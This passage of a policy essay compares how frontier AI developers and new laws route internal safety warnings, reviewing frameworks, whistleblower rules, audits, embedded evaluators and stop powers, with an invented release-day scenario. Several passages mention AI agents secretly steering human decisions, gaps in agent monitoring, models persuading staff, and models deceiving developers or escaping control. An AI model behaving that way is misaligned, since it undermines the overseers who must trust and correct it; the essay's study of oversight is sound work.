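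Risk Reports also come out every three to six months rather than with each new model. An employee whose concern arises at a random moment would wait six to 13 weeks on average for the next one. Anthropic promises a separate risk analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, and another within 30 days of finding that a model it uses internally poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds. The second promise partly covers the danger of models that are never released, but a month is a long time to use such a model before publishing an analysis.

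Until July, everyone with regular clearance could see the full reports. Anthropic now guarantees the full version to at least 200 employees and gives other cleared staff a minimally redacted one. It says some information is too sensitive to share so widely, especially as the company grows. Two hundred readers are still a lot of potential critics, but an employee who would have noticed a mistake may no longer see the relevant page, and each of the 200 may assume that another reader has checked it.

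### What Anthropic's staff can report

Anthropic has a separate channel for suspected breaches of the policy. Staff can report anonymously or under their own names, and can choose among recipients who include the officer and at least one executive who doesn't report to the officer. If the report is about the officer, staff must be able to send it to a board member. The board hears about all reports every quarter, justified or not, and must hear promptly about any confirmed breach that involves a serious safety risk.

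These rules address a problem employees faced at GitHub, where few people could receive a complaint about a founder. The board also learns of reports that an executive finds baseless, so an executive can't make a report disappear by dismissing it. In March, Anthropic (2026) published a revision that added a way to ask informally whether something might be a breach. Detert and colleagues found that people often consult a colleague before going to the boss, and the revision gives them someone official to consult.

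The channel's scope is narrow. AIWI points out in its analysis that the published procedure isn't a complete whistleblowing policy. Anthropic handles other misconduct under rules that it had not made public. But the procedure appears to be open to outside research partners, who may notice things that employees have got used to. Anonymous reports go through NAVEX, the company whose records Stubben and Welch studied.

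Anthropic's changes to the policy also changed what counts as a breach. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the company originally committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't have adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level. An employee who saw training continue without those safeguards could have reported a violation. Under the current policy, Anthropic commits to delay only in certain competitive situations, such as when it has a clear lead or when every competitor with a comparable model has strong safety measures. In other situations, an employee can argue that going ahead is reckless but may have no violation to report.

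Anthropic argues in its defence that if a careful developer stops alone, the least careful ones may set the pace. It also says that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks that appropriate. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported that the company did so in late November, when its chief executive announced that it had paused the general release of new advanced models. A rule that leaders would abandon under pressure might not have helped employees much either. But a commitment to pause gives everyone else something to hold leaders to, which is missing when leaders are simply free to decide.

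Staff can also speak outside the company to some extent. Anthropic promises not to impose non-disparagement agreements that could discourage people from publicly raising safety concerns, which was the first request in the Right to Warn letter. An outside reviewer checks roughly once a year whether the company followed its own procedures. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic has begun working with the outside evaluators to whom he had promised employee-level access. A worried researcher might find it easier to talk to one of these evaluators than to call a regulator, but how much that helped would depend largely on whether the evaluator could act on the concern.

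### Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta, xAI and DeepSeek

Google DeepMind leaves the main decisions to committees. Once a model reaches an alert threshold, bodies such as its AGI Safety Council review and approve the plan for handling the risk. This is consistent with Hassabis's loss of the deciding vote, because authority lies partly with Google's corporate bodies. Committees can correct an individual's mistakes, but a tester who needed to reach one quickly would have to know who could call a meeting.

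Microsoft's framework is the most conventional. Executive officers or their delegates decide whether to deploy a model, subject to the usual internal audit and board oversight. Employees can report concerns about the framework through the company's existing channels, anonymously if they wish, and Microsoft promises to protect them from retaliation. This gives engineers a reasonably clear route, but it is probably the same one used for other workplace complaints, such as those about expenses, so whoever answers may not be able to judge a technical claim.

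At Meta, a leadership team can approve a release, ask for more tests or require more safeguards. The company committed in 2025 to stop developing a model that reached its critical risk level if it could not reduce the danger. It did not explain how someone could challenge the leadership team's assessment.

xAI took a different approach by planning to give each major risk, such as loss of control over a model, its own designated owner. This resembles the safety lead who improved the results of AI teams in the experiments by Srinivasan and colleagues. The lead in those experiments could change any file, though, and xAI did not specify whether its risk owners could block a release. Its framework also refers to protection for employees who tell government agencies about imminent threats to public safety.

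DeepSeek appears to have published no comparable framework. In December 2024 it was one of 17 Chinese companies that signed a set of voluntary safety commitments, including one to set up a safety team or a similar structure for managing risk. It has also reported safety test results for its models. But outsiders who want to know who can stop a release have only Liang Wenfeng's descriptions of a workplace where people write little down. The company may have internal rules that it doesn't share.

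### A score for each framework

The most detailed comparison of these documents comes from SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates AI companies' risk management. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scores the frameworks of 12 companies on 65 weighted criteria. Each of the 780 scores is a percentage, supported by quotations and reasons. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and treats risks, and how it governs the whole process. Governance includes who makes decisions and who can challenge them, as well as audit, board oversight, risk culture and transparency.

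The overall scores were low, ranging from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that matched the best of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54%. The difference was largest for governance:

| Area | Median | Best available from peers |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Treating risks | 21% | 54% |
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |

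Companies could therefore improve their governance a lot by copying one another. Testing a model for unknown dangers may require new science, but companies can appoint someone to be responsible for the tests without it. Yet the median score for having an executive risk officer was zero. Anthropic scored 75%, and Microsoft, Cohere and the Emirati company G42 scored 25% each. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero on internal audit.

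Stelling and colleagues also found that it was often unclear who had the final decision or a veto. Most companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important actions, including pausing development. This wording gives a worried tester little to rely on, because an executive can briefly consider a pause, reject it, and still have kept the promise.

Most companies scored close to zero on commitments to look for previously unknown risks. OpenAI's missed warning in May concerned such a risk. A framework that lists only familiar dangers, such as biological weapons and hacking, gives an employee no obvious way to classify an unfamiliar one.

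The scores measure whether a commitment appears in a document, and Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that this may not reflect what a company does. Scoring also involved judgement. The criteria come from industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance, which mostly have formal hierarchies, so a flat company where warnings travelled quickly and people acted on them would still score badly if it had no risk officer or audit department. The low scores therefore show that outsiders have little basis for trusting informal companies, not that these companies handle warnings worse.

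Anthropic has also rewritten its policy since the assessment, so its 34% applies to an older version. Later changes include more powers for the Trust. Since April, it has been able to request an outside review of a Risk Report, and it must approve the reviewers.

### Laws in California, New York and Illinois

Company rules on reporting now have some legal backing. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, forbids frontier developers from punishing certain employees for disclosing a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of SB 53. These employees may tell the state's attorney general, a federal authority, a person with authority over them, or another employee the law protects who has authority to investigate or correct the problem.

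The protection applies to employees who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. These employees are fairly easy to identify in a company with clear roles. Where people choose their own work, an engineer who discovers a danger by accident might later have to argue that safety was part of the job. The engineer might also report the danger to a colleague who turns out to have no authority to correct it. Other employment laws may still protect the engineer, but loose roles make this law harder to rely on.

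Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also provide an anonymous internal channel. They must give the person who reported a concern monthly updates on the investigation, and share reports with officers and directors at least quarterly, leaving out any officer or director whom the report accuses. The monthly update is valuable because silence after a report can look like indifference, but both intervals are too long to help with a concern raised two days before a release.

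These larger developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. Stelling and colleagues note that fines can reach $1 million for each violation, though it isn't legally clear what counts as one. A company with a vague framework presumably has less to violate, so the law may discourage precise promises about who must stop what.

Developers in California have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The definition is fairly narrow and mostly covers incidents that hurt people, along with some in which a model deceives its developer to evade control. A break-in at another company by AI agents might not qualify if no one was injured. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, sets a 72-hour deadline and also requires large developers to publish frameworks. It seems to leave whistleblower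 protection to the state's general employment law.

A 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents also gives a company a reason to decide in advance whom every team must tell. The company can't meet the deadline if one team knows about an incident but the person who files reports doesn't.

Illinois is the first US state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). To check whether a company followed its framework, an auditor will need dated records of who raised a concern and who decided what to do about it. A company managed like DeepSeek, where little is written down, would have few such records to examine.

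### European rules

The European Union's AI Act applies to companies that offer the most capable general-purpose models in Europe. They can show that they comply by following a code of practice, which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed in 2025. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

That chapter divides responsibility more clearly than most of the companies' own frameworks do. Someone must own each serious risk. Someone else, such as a chief risk officer, must support and monitor how the owners manage it, and another person or body, such as an internal auditor, must provide assurance that the process works. The board or a similar body must oversee all of them. This arrangement is close to the independent reporting line that Hopkins recommended to companies such as BP.

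The code also lists signs of a healthy culture of speaking up, including anonymous surveys in which staff say they feel comfortable raising concerns and know where to take them, and reporting channels that people use. Use of the channels is better evidence than survey answers because people are bad at predicting whether they would object, as the sensory-deprivation experiment showed. A developer could have excellent survey results and still get very few warnings when a warning would delay a launch.

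Since August 2026, the EU's general whistleblower law has also protected people who report breaches of the AI Act. It requires companies with 50 or more workers to name an impartial person or department to follow up on reports, and it lets staff report to the authorities without trying the internal channel first.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, six American companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists them as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. According to Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety*, the accord has four layers: controls, internal monitoring, independent audits and board oversight.

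The companies and the government's task force set deadlines on 3 December for four central goals of what Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), quoting Semafor, calls a nonbinding accord. The Chinese technology site IT之家's *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制* (2026) gives the fullest list:

| Deadline | What each company should have |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | An internal safety team |
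| 31 December 2026 | An outside auditor |
| 31 January 2027 | An independent committee to review whether it is keeping to the accord |
| 31 January 2027 | Standards for its internal controls |

*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) describes the January review as conducted by the companies' boards. The companies and the government have not yet fully defined which "key areas" the new controls should monitor. A company could therefore hire its auditor a month before it has a standard for the audit.

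Most of the signatories already have people working on safety, so the first deadline may change little. None of the four gives those people the power to stop a release or specifies whom they should report to. A safety team reporting to the executive who wants to launch the model would meet the deadline but repeat the arrangement that failed at BP. Still, even if there is no fine, a chief executive who has publicly agreed to an audit and a review committee will find it harder to explain why neither exists.

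### Jobs that a flat firm would have to create

A company without managers could comply with nearly all of these rules. None of them requires several layers of management or prevents researchers from choosing their own projects. But many assume that particular people have particular responsibilities. Europe's whistleblower law requires someone to follow up reports. California's law requires officers or directors to receive them, and its protection for internal reports assumes that someone has authority to fix the problem. The European code requires one person to own a risk and someone else to check how the owner handles it.

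Zappos under holacracy could have added these as written roles, and Morning Star could have put them into its employees' contracts. Valve or DeepSeek would find it harder, because informality is part of how they work. If everyone shares responsibility for safety, nobody can follow up a complaint about it impartially. A founder could take on all the roles, but would then be investigating complaints about their own decisions.

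Peers can also punish someone in ways that these rules don't easily cover. The rules are mostly written for retaliation by an employer, such as a dismissal or a lost promotion. At a self-managing company, elected colleagues may set pay, and a researcher who delayed a popular launch might find that nobody wanted to join their next project. The researcher would have difficulty proving that this was retaliation, and there might be no manager with the authority to correct it.

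## Proposed structures for decisions on risky releases

Proposals differ on whether employees, outsiders or elected staff representatives should fill the jobs that a flat firm would have to create. Frontier developers have tried very few of these proposals, so the case for them rests mostly on comparisons with other industries.

### A named decider, a supervisor and two clocks

Rosenbacke and colleagues want AI developers to answer three questions publicly. Who inside the company can block a decision, and who is accountable for approving it? Who outside the company checks the decision, and what can they do if they disagree? What happens when AI builds AI faster than anyone can check it? They want each answer to include a named person, the date the arrangement takes effect, a number that someone else could measure, and a procedure for stopping that someone has used or rehearsed in front of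 independent observers.

The requirement about stops exists because a company can easily write down a power to stop work that nobody would dare to use. A developer that has never used or tested a stop may say so instead, and Rosenbacke and colleagues would prefer that to a description of a process. OpenAI's pause in August would count as a stop used by its leaders, but the company would need a separate rehearsal to show that an on-call engineer can also halt work.

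More stops aren't necessarily better, since they can result from careful supervision or from careless work beforehand. Rosenbacke and colleagues think the most informative number is how many decisions changed after someone challenged them. A company could inflate that number by proposing reckless plans and then withdrawing them, but the number would still be more informative than a policy document.

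The first proposed measure is a written record of every consequential decision, which staff must start before acting on the decision. The record lists who supplied the evidence, who objected and what they said, who decided, whether anyone could still stop or undo the decision, and eventually what happened. The objector's pay and promotion must not depend on the decision going ahead. The public sees a summary that names the decider but not the objectors. AI agents would also need a named owner, a stated purpose and an expiry date.

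A named owner could become a scapegoat for a failure that many people contributed to. Fear of blame could also lead owners to choose whatever is easiest to defend, like a surgeon who turns away the sickest patients to keep their death rate down. Rosenbacke and colleagues would therefore have reviewers judge how someone decided, such as whether they answered a warning in writing, rather than the outcome. They admit that this only reduces the problem. The company would also have to publish who can overrule each owner, which should make it harder to put a junior manager's name on the chief executive's decision.

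The person who signs off on a release may also not be the one who really decides. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) cites a trial in which people chose the option that their AI agent was secretly favouring 86% of the time. Some of them might have chosen it anyway, so the figure doesn't measure the agents' influence. But if AI agents run the tests, summarise the results and recommend a release, a human signature may add very little. The paper proposes that companies disclose which decisions they reserve for people, and every case in which an agent made one of them.

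The second measure is a supervisor inside each company, with an employee's access and the power to halt any action on a short, published list. The list might include starting a very large training run, releasing a model above a stated level of capability, or letting agents work outside an isolated environment. All participating developers would pay into a common fund for the supervisors, whom no chief executive could dismiss. Rosenbacke and colleagues acknowledge that supervisors can fail to use their powers. Switzerland's financial regulator had worried about Credit Suisse for years but never used its strongest power, and the bank collapsed over a weekend in 2023.

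Under the third measure, developers would publish how long each model took to build and how long an independent team took to complete a review whose contents it had fixed in advance. Suppose a developer builds a model every four months, and its one review team needs six months for each. After two years, the developer will have built six models and the team will have finished reviewing three. Rosenbacke and colleagues use the term "review debt" for the unresolved findings a company carries into its next model. They propose that each developer state in advance what it must finish checking before it takes the next step. The two figures are only a warning sign, because a slow review can still be a bad one.

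Three of the paper's four authors disclose that they work on tools for this kind of decision review. They also say that the theories they draw on don't establish that the measures would work.

### Auditors who answer to the board

*Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023) makes the more conventional proposal that developers employ internal auditors, who check whether the company's risk management works and report to the board instead of to senior managers. The chief risk officer tells the board how large the risks are, and the head of audit tells it how far to trust that assessment. Most directors work part-time, and without internal auditors they depend on what executives choose to tell them.

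Auditors at an AI developer could ask why nobody had tested for a particular danger, or sit in when the people who built a model discuss its safety results. They could also check whether staff were following the safety framework or only ticking boxes. Schuett expects some box-ticking, because a pause is so expensive that everyone involved has a reason to conclude that the safeguards are adequate.

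Auditors could also take reports from whistleblowers, although this isn't typically part of their job. In Schuett's example, an engineer thinks a model shows early signs of seeking power, but the research lead wants to release it and threatens to fire the engineer for speaking up. The engineer could bypass the research lead by going to the auditors, who could tell the board without any secrets leaving the company. The auditors couldn't block the release themselves.

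Audits are also slow. OpenAI spent six months on safety work before it released GPT-4 in 2023, and Schuett thinks internal auditors might have delayed the release by further weeks or months. Two days before a release, an auditor has time to pass on a message but not to do an audit. Senior managers also often find informal ways to influence auditors, and few people know both auditing and AI.

Audits can become a formality. Schuett mentions a long-standing worry that companies gain more from being seen to have an audit than from what the auditors find. An auditor who only confirms that an escalation policy exists will learn little about whether it works. The auditor could learn more by planting a fake alarming result, with the board's permission, and timing how long it takes to reach someone who can act. Studies in other industries have linked internal audit to stronger controls and better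 fraud prevention, but that may be because well-run companies are more likely to have good auditors.

### Evaluators inside the building

An outsider who works in the company's offices might see what a visiting auditor would miss. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) recommends giving independent evaluators continuous access to a developer's systems, documents and staff, much like an employee's. In March 2026, one person from METR tried this at Anthropic for three weeks and found several previously unknown weaknesses in how the company monitored its AI agents. Anthropic fixed one of them within 24 hours. However, METR's report describes no formal procedure to follow if the company had refused to fix a weakness.

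Charnock and colleagues propose that evaluators take serious findings to a designated senior employee responsible for safety, then to the board, and in exceptional cases to the government. However, the senior employee may play down a finding or lack influence, the board may not be independent enough, and a company may refuse to host anyone who could report it to the government. The evaluators would also publish a detailed report at least once a quarter.

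Evaluators who attend meetings can see whether people follow the written rules, which would be especially useful at a company with an informal culture. Staff might also tell the evaluators about worries they haven't raised with a manager. But staff might censor themselves or move sensitive discussions to places the evaluators can't see, which would be easy at a company that already makes many of its decisions in private chats.

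Rosenbacke and colleagues object that an evaluator who can only inspect, warn and publish can't stop a release. A company that pays its evaluator could also choose the most lenient one. The Decoder reports that Anthropic has proposed rules requiring large developers to hire at least one evaluator with no financial ties to them. A system that rated evaluators and assigned them to developers would prevent companies from choosing lenient ones.

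### A stop for any engineer

Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, gives individual staff the most power. The proposal is for a project run by the US government, and it works roughly like this:

1. Any member of the technical staff who suspects an extreme and imminent danger can halt a training run.
2. One senior colleague, chosen by rota, carries out the instruction. During that duty the colleague has no contact with the model, in case it has become good at persuading people.
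3. The person who called the halt justifies it to the compliance and risk-monitoring teams, perhaps within an hour.
4. If the threat seems credible, it goes to the board and a senior government official within several more hours. Longer halts need more senior approval.
5. The board decides whether to restart, after the technical team has presented evidence that this would be safe.

Many people can therefore call a short halt but only a few can prolong it, so this arrangement would block fewer good projects than a universal veto. A spy who wanted to slow the project down, for example, could still abuse the right. Hastings-Woodhouse considers a weaker version in which staff can only request a pause and the compliance or risk-monitoring team must answer quickly. That would protect better against sabotage, but it would be too slow if a model could escape control within minutes, which some researchers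 think is possible.

It seems more likely that nobody would use the right. Hastings-Woodhouse and Rosenbacke et al. both cite Toyota's cord as a precedent, but halting a training run would be far rarer and more expensive than pulling the cord.

Drills might help AI developers escalate safety concerns. Hastings-Woodhouse describes CRITIC, a system the US government set up in 1959 to send urgent intelligence to the president. In its first year, it cut the average delivery time from nine and a half hours to under one hour, and officials still practise, aiming to deliver a message within ten minutes. Such drills mainly speed up messages, so engineers would still need separate practice in halting a run.

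For slower disagreements, Hastings-Woodhouse recommends copying the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, where a three-person panel reviews an employee's technical objection. The panelists are ideally experts from outside the employee's chain of command, and the employee can appeal the result. In the AI project, a surrogate could argue the case to keep the objector anonymous. This is better than a suggestion box because the panel has to reach a decision.

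### Leaving it to the researchers

More central control could discourage the people who work most closely with the model from raising concerns. If a committee is responsible for the decision, researchers may assume that it has already considered their concern, or may learn that raising one only leads to more paperwork. Some people therefore want researchers to have more power.

Brookings' *Researchers United?*, a commentary by a venture capitalist who invests in AI, makes perhaps the strongest published case for giving researchers more say over releases. It argues that researchers understand the technology best, may notice risks before their leaders do and can act much faster than governments. They are also so scarce that companies can't risk losing them. The commentary suggests researchers could elect a representative to the board or form works councils, which are staff bodies that advise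 management. But it concedes that perhaps no employee can stop a release alone.

This is an argument for giving the workforce collective power through formal bodies, which is different from letting each team decide on its own releases. Collective power also isn't reliably cautious. The commentary cites Sam Altman's return in 2023 as an example of what staff can achieve, but in that case the staff overruled a board.

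Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, has defended flat structures for research. According to Fortune (2025), he called the leadership of the company's core superintelligence team "very flat", compared the team to a group science project, and said he didn't set it deadlines. The lack of deadlines could be good for safety, because it gives researchers less reason to hide bad results. But this argument doesn't apply to releases, which have dates and affect the public.

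The forum essay *"Carefully Bootstrapped Alignment" is organizationally hard* supports part of the researchers' case. It argues that staff who don't believe in a danger will find ways around the safety rules or leave for a company with fewer of them, so everyone with influence, including engineers, has to see being ready to stop as one of their main duties. The essay also says that projects need owners with authority and the chief executive's clear backing, so it doesn't treat a good culture as a substitute for naming someone responsible. Stelling and colleagues found that most developers' frameworks commit to little on risk culture, scoring 8 of 12 companies at 10% or lower.

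### Pressure from rivals

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) acknowledges that commercial incentives can set off a race to the bottom. No internal decision structure removes this pressure, but a good one can at least show whether leaders released a model because they thought it was safe or because they feared falling behind.

Rosenbacke and colleagues try to avoid the problem by first asking companies only to publish who holds which powers, their decision summaries, the two review times and the rule for what they must finish checking. A company can do this alone without slowing down. Binding stops would come later, once enough developers had signed a contract, and eventually through law. This makes the proposal easier to start, but the part a company can do alone doesn't stop any releases.

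*Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* proposes a pledge for staff instead. Each person who signed would stop work on advancing AI for a set number of months, but only if enough people at every frontier developer had signed too. This condition means that nobody would have to walk out alone, but also that a single company with too few signatories could keep the pledge from taking effect. Even if the pledge worked, it would address the race in general and be far too slow a response to one alarming test.

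*Employee Incentives Make AGI Lab Pauses More Costly* warns that companies have a strong incentive never to pause if a pause would anger employees, who might then take their skills to a rival. It suggests giving employees early warning, other projects or even years of paid time off. Other projects seem the most practical option for a short delay, since a company could plan them before it needed them.

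### An illustration: an odd result two days before a release

In this invented example, an engineer finishes testing a model at 4 pm on Tuesday, and the company plans to release it at 4 pm on Thursday. The engineer has asked the model 200 times for help with growing a dangerous virus, and an automatic grader has marked three of the answers as useful. The previous model gave no useful answers in 200 attempts. If both models were equally likely to give a useful answer, all three would come from the new model about one time in eight, so the result could easily be chance.

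Running the test another 2,000 times would take 16 hours. A biologist would then need 12 hours to judge whether the answers would actually help anyone. Together the checks take 28 hours, so somebody has to start them by noon on Wednesday. Each day of delay would cost the company $2 million.

**(a) In a flat team with no owner**, the engineer may say nothing, assuming the other testers have seen the same result. If the engineer does post it, one colleague asks whether the grader is broken, a respected researcher replies that it often is, and the team moves on to another topic. By noon on Wednesday, nobody has rejected the warning or started the checks. The colleague who releases the model on Thursday either hasn't read the discussion or thinks it settled the question.

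The same team could also overreact. Suppose two people object strongly, others join them, and someone with access to the release system switches the release off. The biologist then finds that the answers are useless, but nobody has the authority to end the discussion. The argument lasts ten days and costs $20 million, unless an impatient colleague switches the release back on. Anyone could have done the same if the danger had been real.

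**(b) A safety team that answers to the product head.** The engineer tells the safety lead, who starts the checks that evening because investigating such results is the safety team's job. By Wednesday night the lead knows that the slips weren't due to chance and that the biologist thinks the answers might save a trained person some time. The lead must then tell the product head, who decides the lead's promotion and whose own bonus depends on the launch. The warning will go no further if the lead describes it as a minor issue to watch after release, or if the lead is blunt and the product head asks for proof of danger that nobody can supply in a day.

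This structure probably causes the fewest needless delays, because one person can dismiss a mistaken warning in minutes. That is an advantage if most odd results are mistakes. But a product head who fears blame after a recent scandal might cancel the launch before the checks are finished, and a safety lead who has lost several arguments might start to exaggerate.

**(c) Open discussion with a named decider, individual stop authority and an independent reporting line.** The engineer posts the result and places a hold, which needs no one's approval and moves the release to Friday afternoon. The hold alerts the named decider and a safety officer who reports to the board. The safety officer starts the checks on Tuesday evening, while colleagues in the open channel suggest what might be wrong with the grader. The decider must approve the release in writing or postpone it. If the safety officer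 disagrees with an approval, the release is delayed until a board committee rules.

The warning can still have no effect. The engineer may be afraid to place the hold, particularly if nobody has ever used one. The decider and the safety officer may both rely on a faulty summary of the test, or the committee may agree to a release because a rival has just launched.

False alarms will probably be most common here, but most should be cheap. If the decider can lift a hold as soon as the checks come back clean, a false alarm delays the release by at most a day. With six releases a year and a false hold before every second one, the company would lose up to $6 million a year, less than a third of what the ten-day argument cost the flat team. The expensive false alarms would come from the safety officer and the committee. A safety officer who gets blamed for disasters but never for delays may send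 every doubtful case to the committee, and if the committee takes three weeks to meet, one false alarm costs $42 million. The committee therefore also needs a deadline, and members who can meet at a day's notice.
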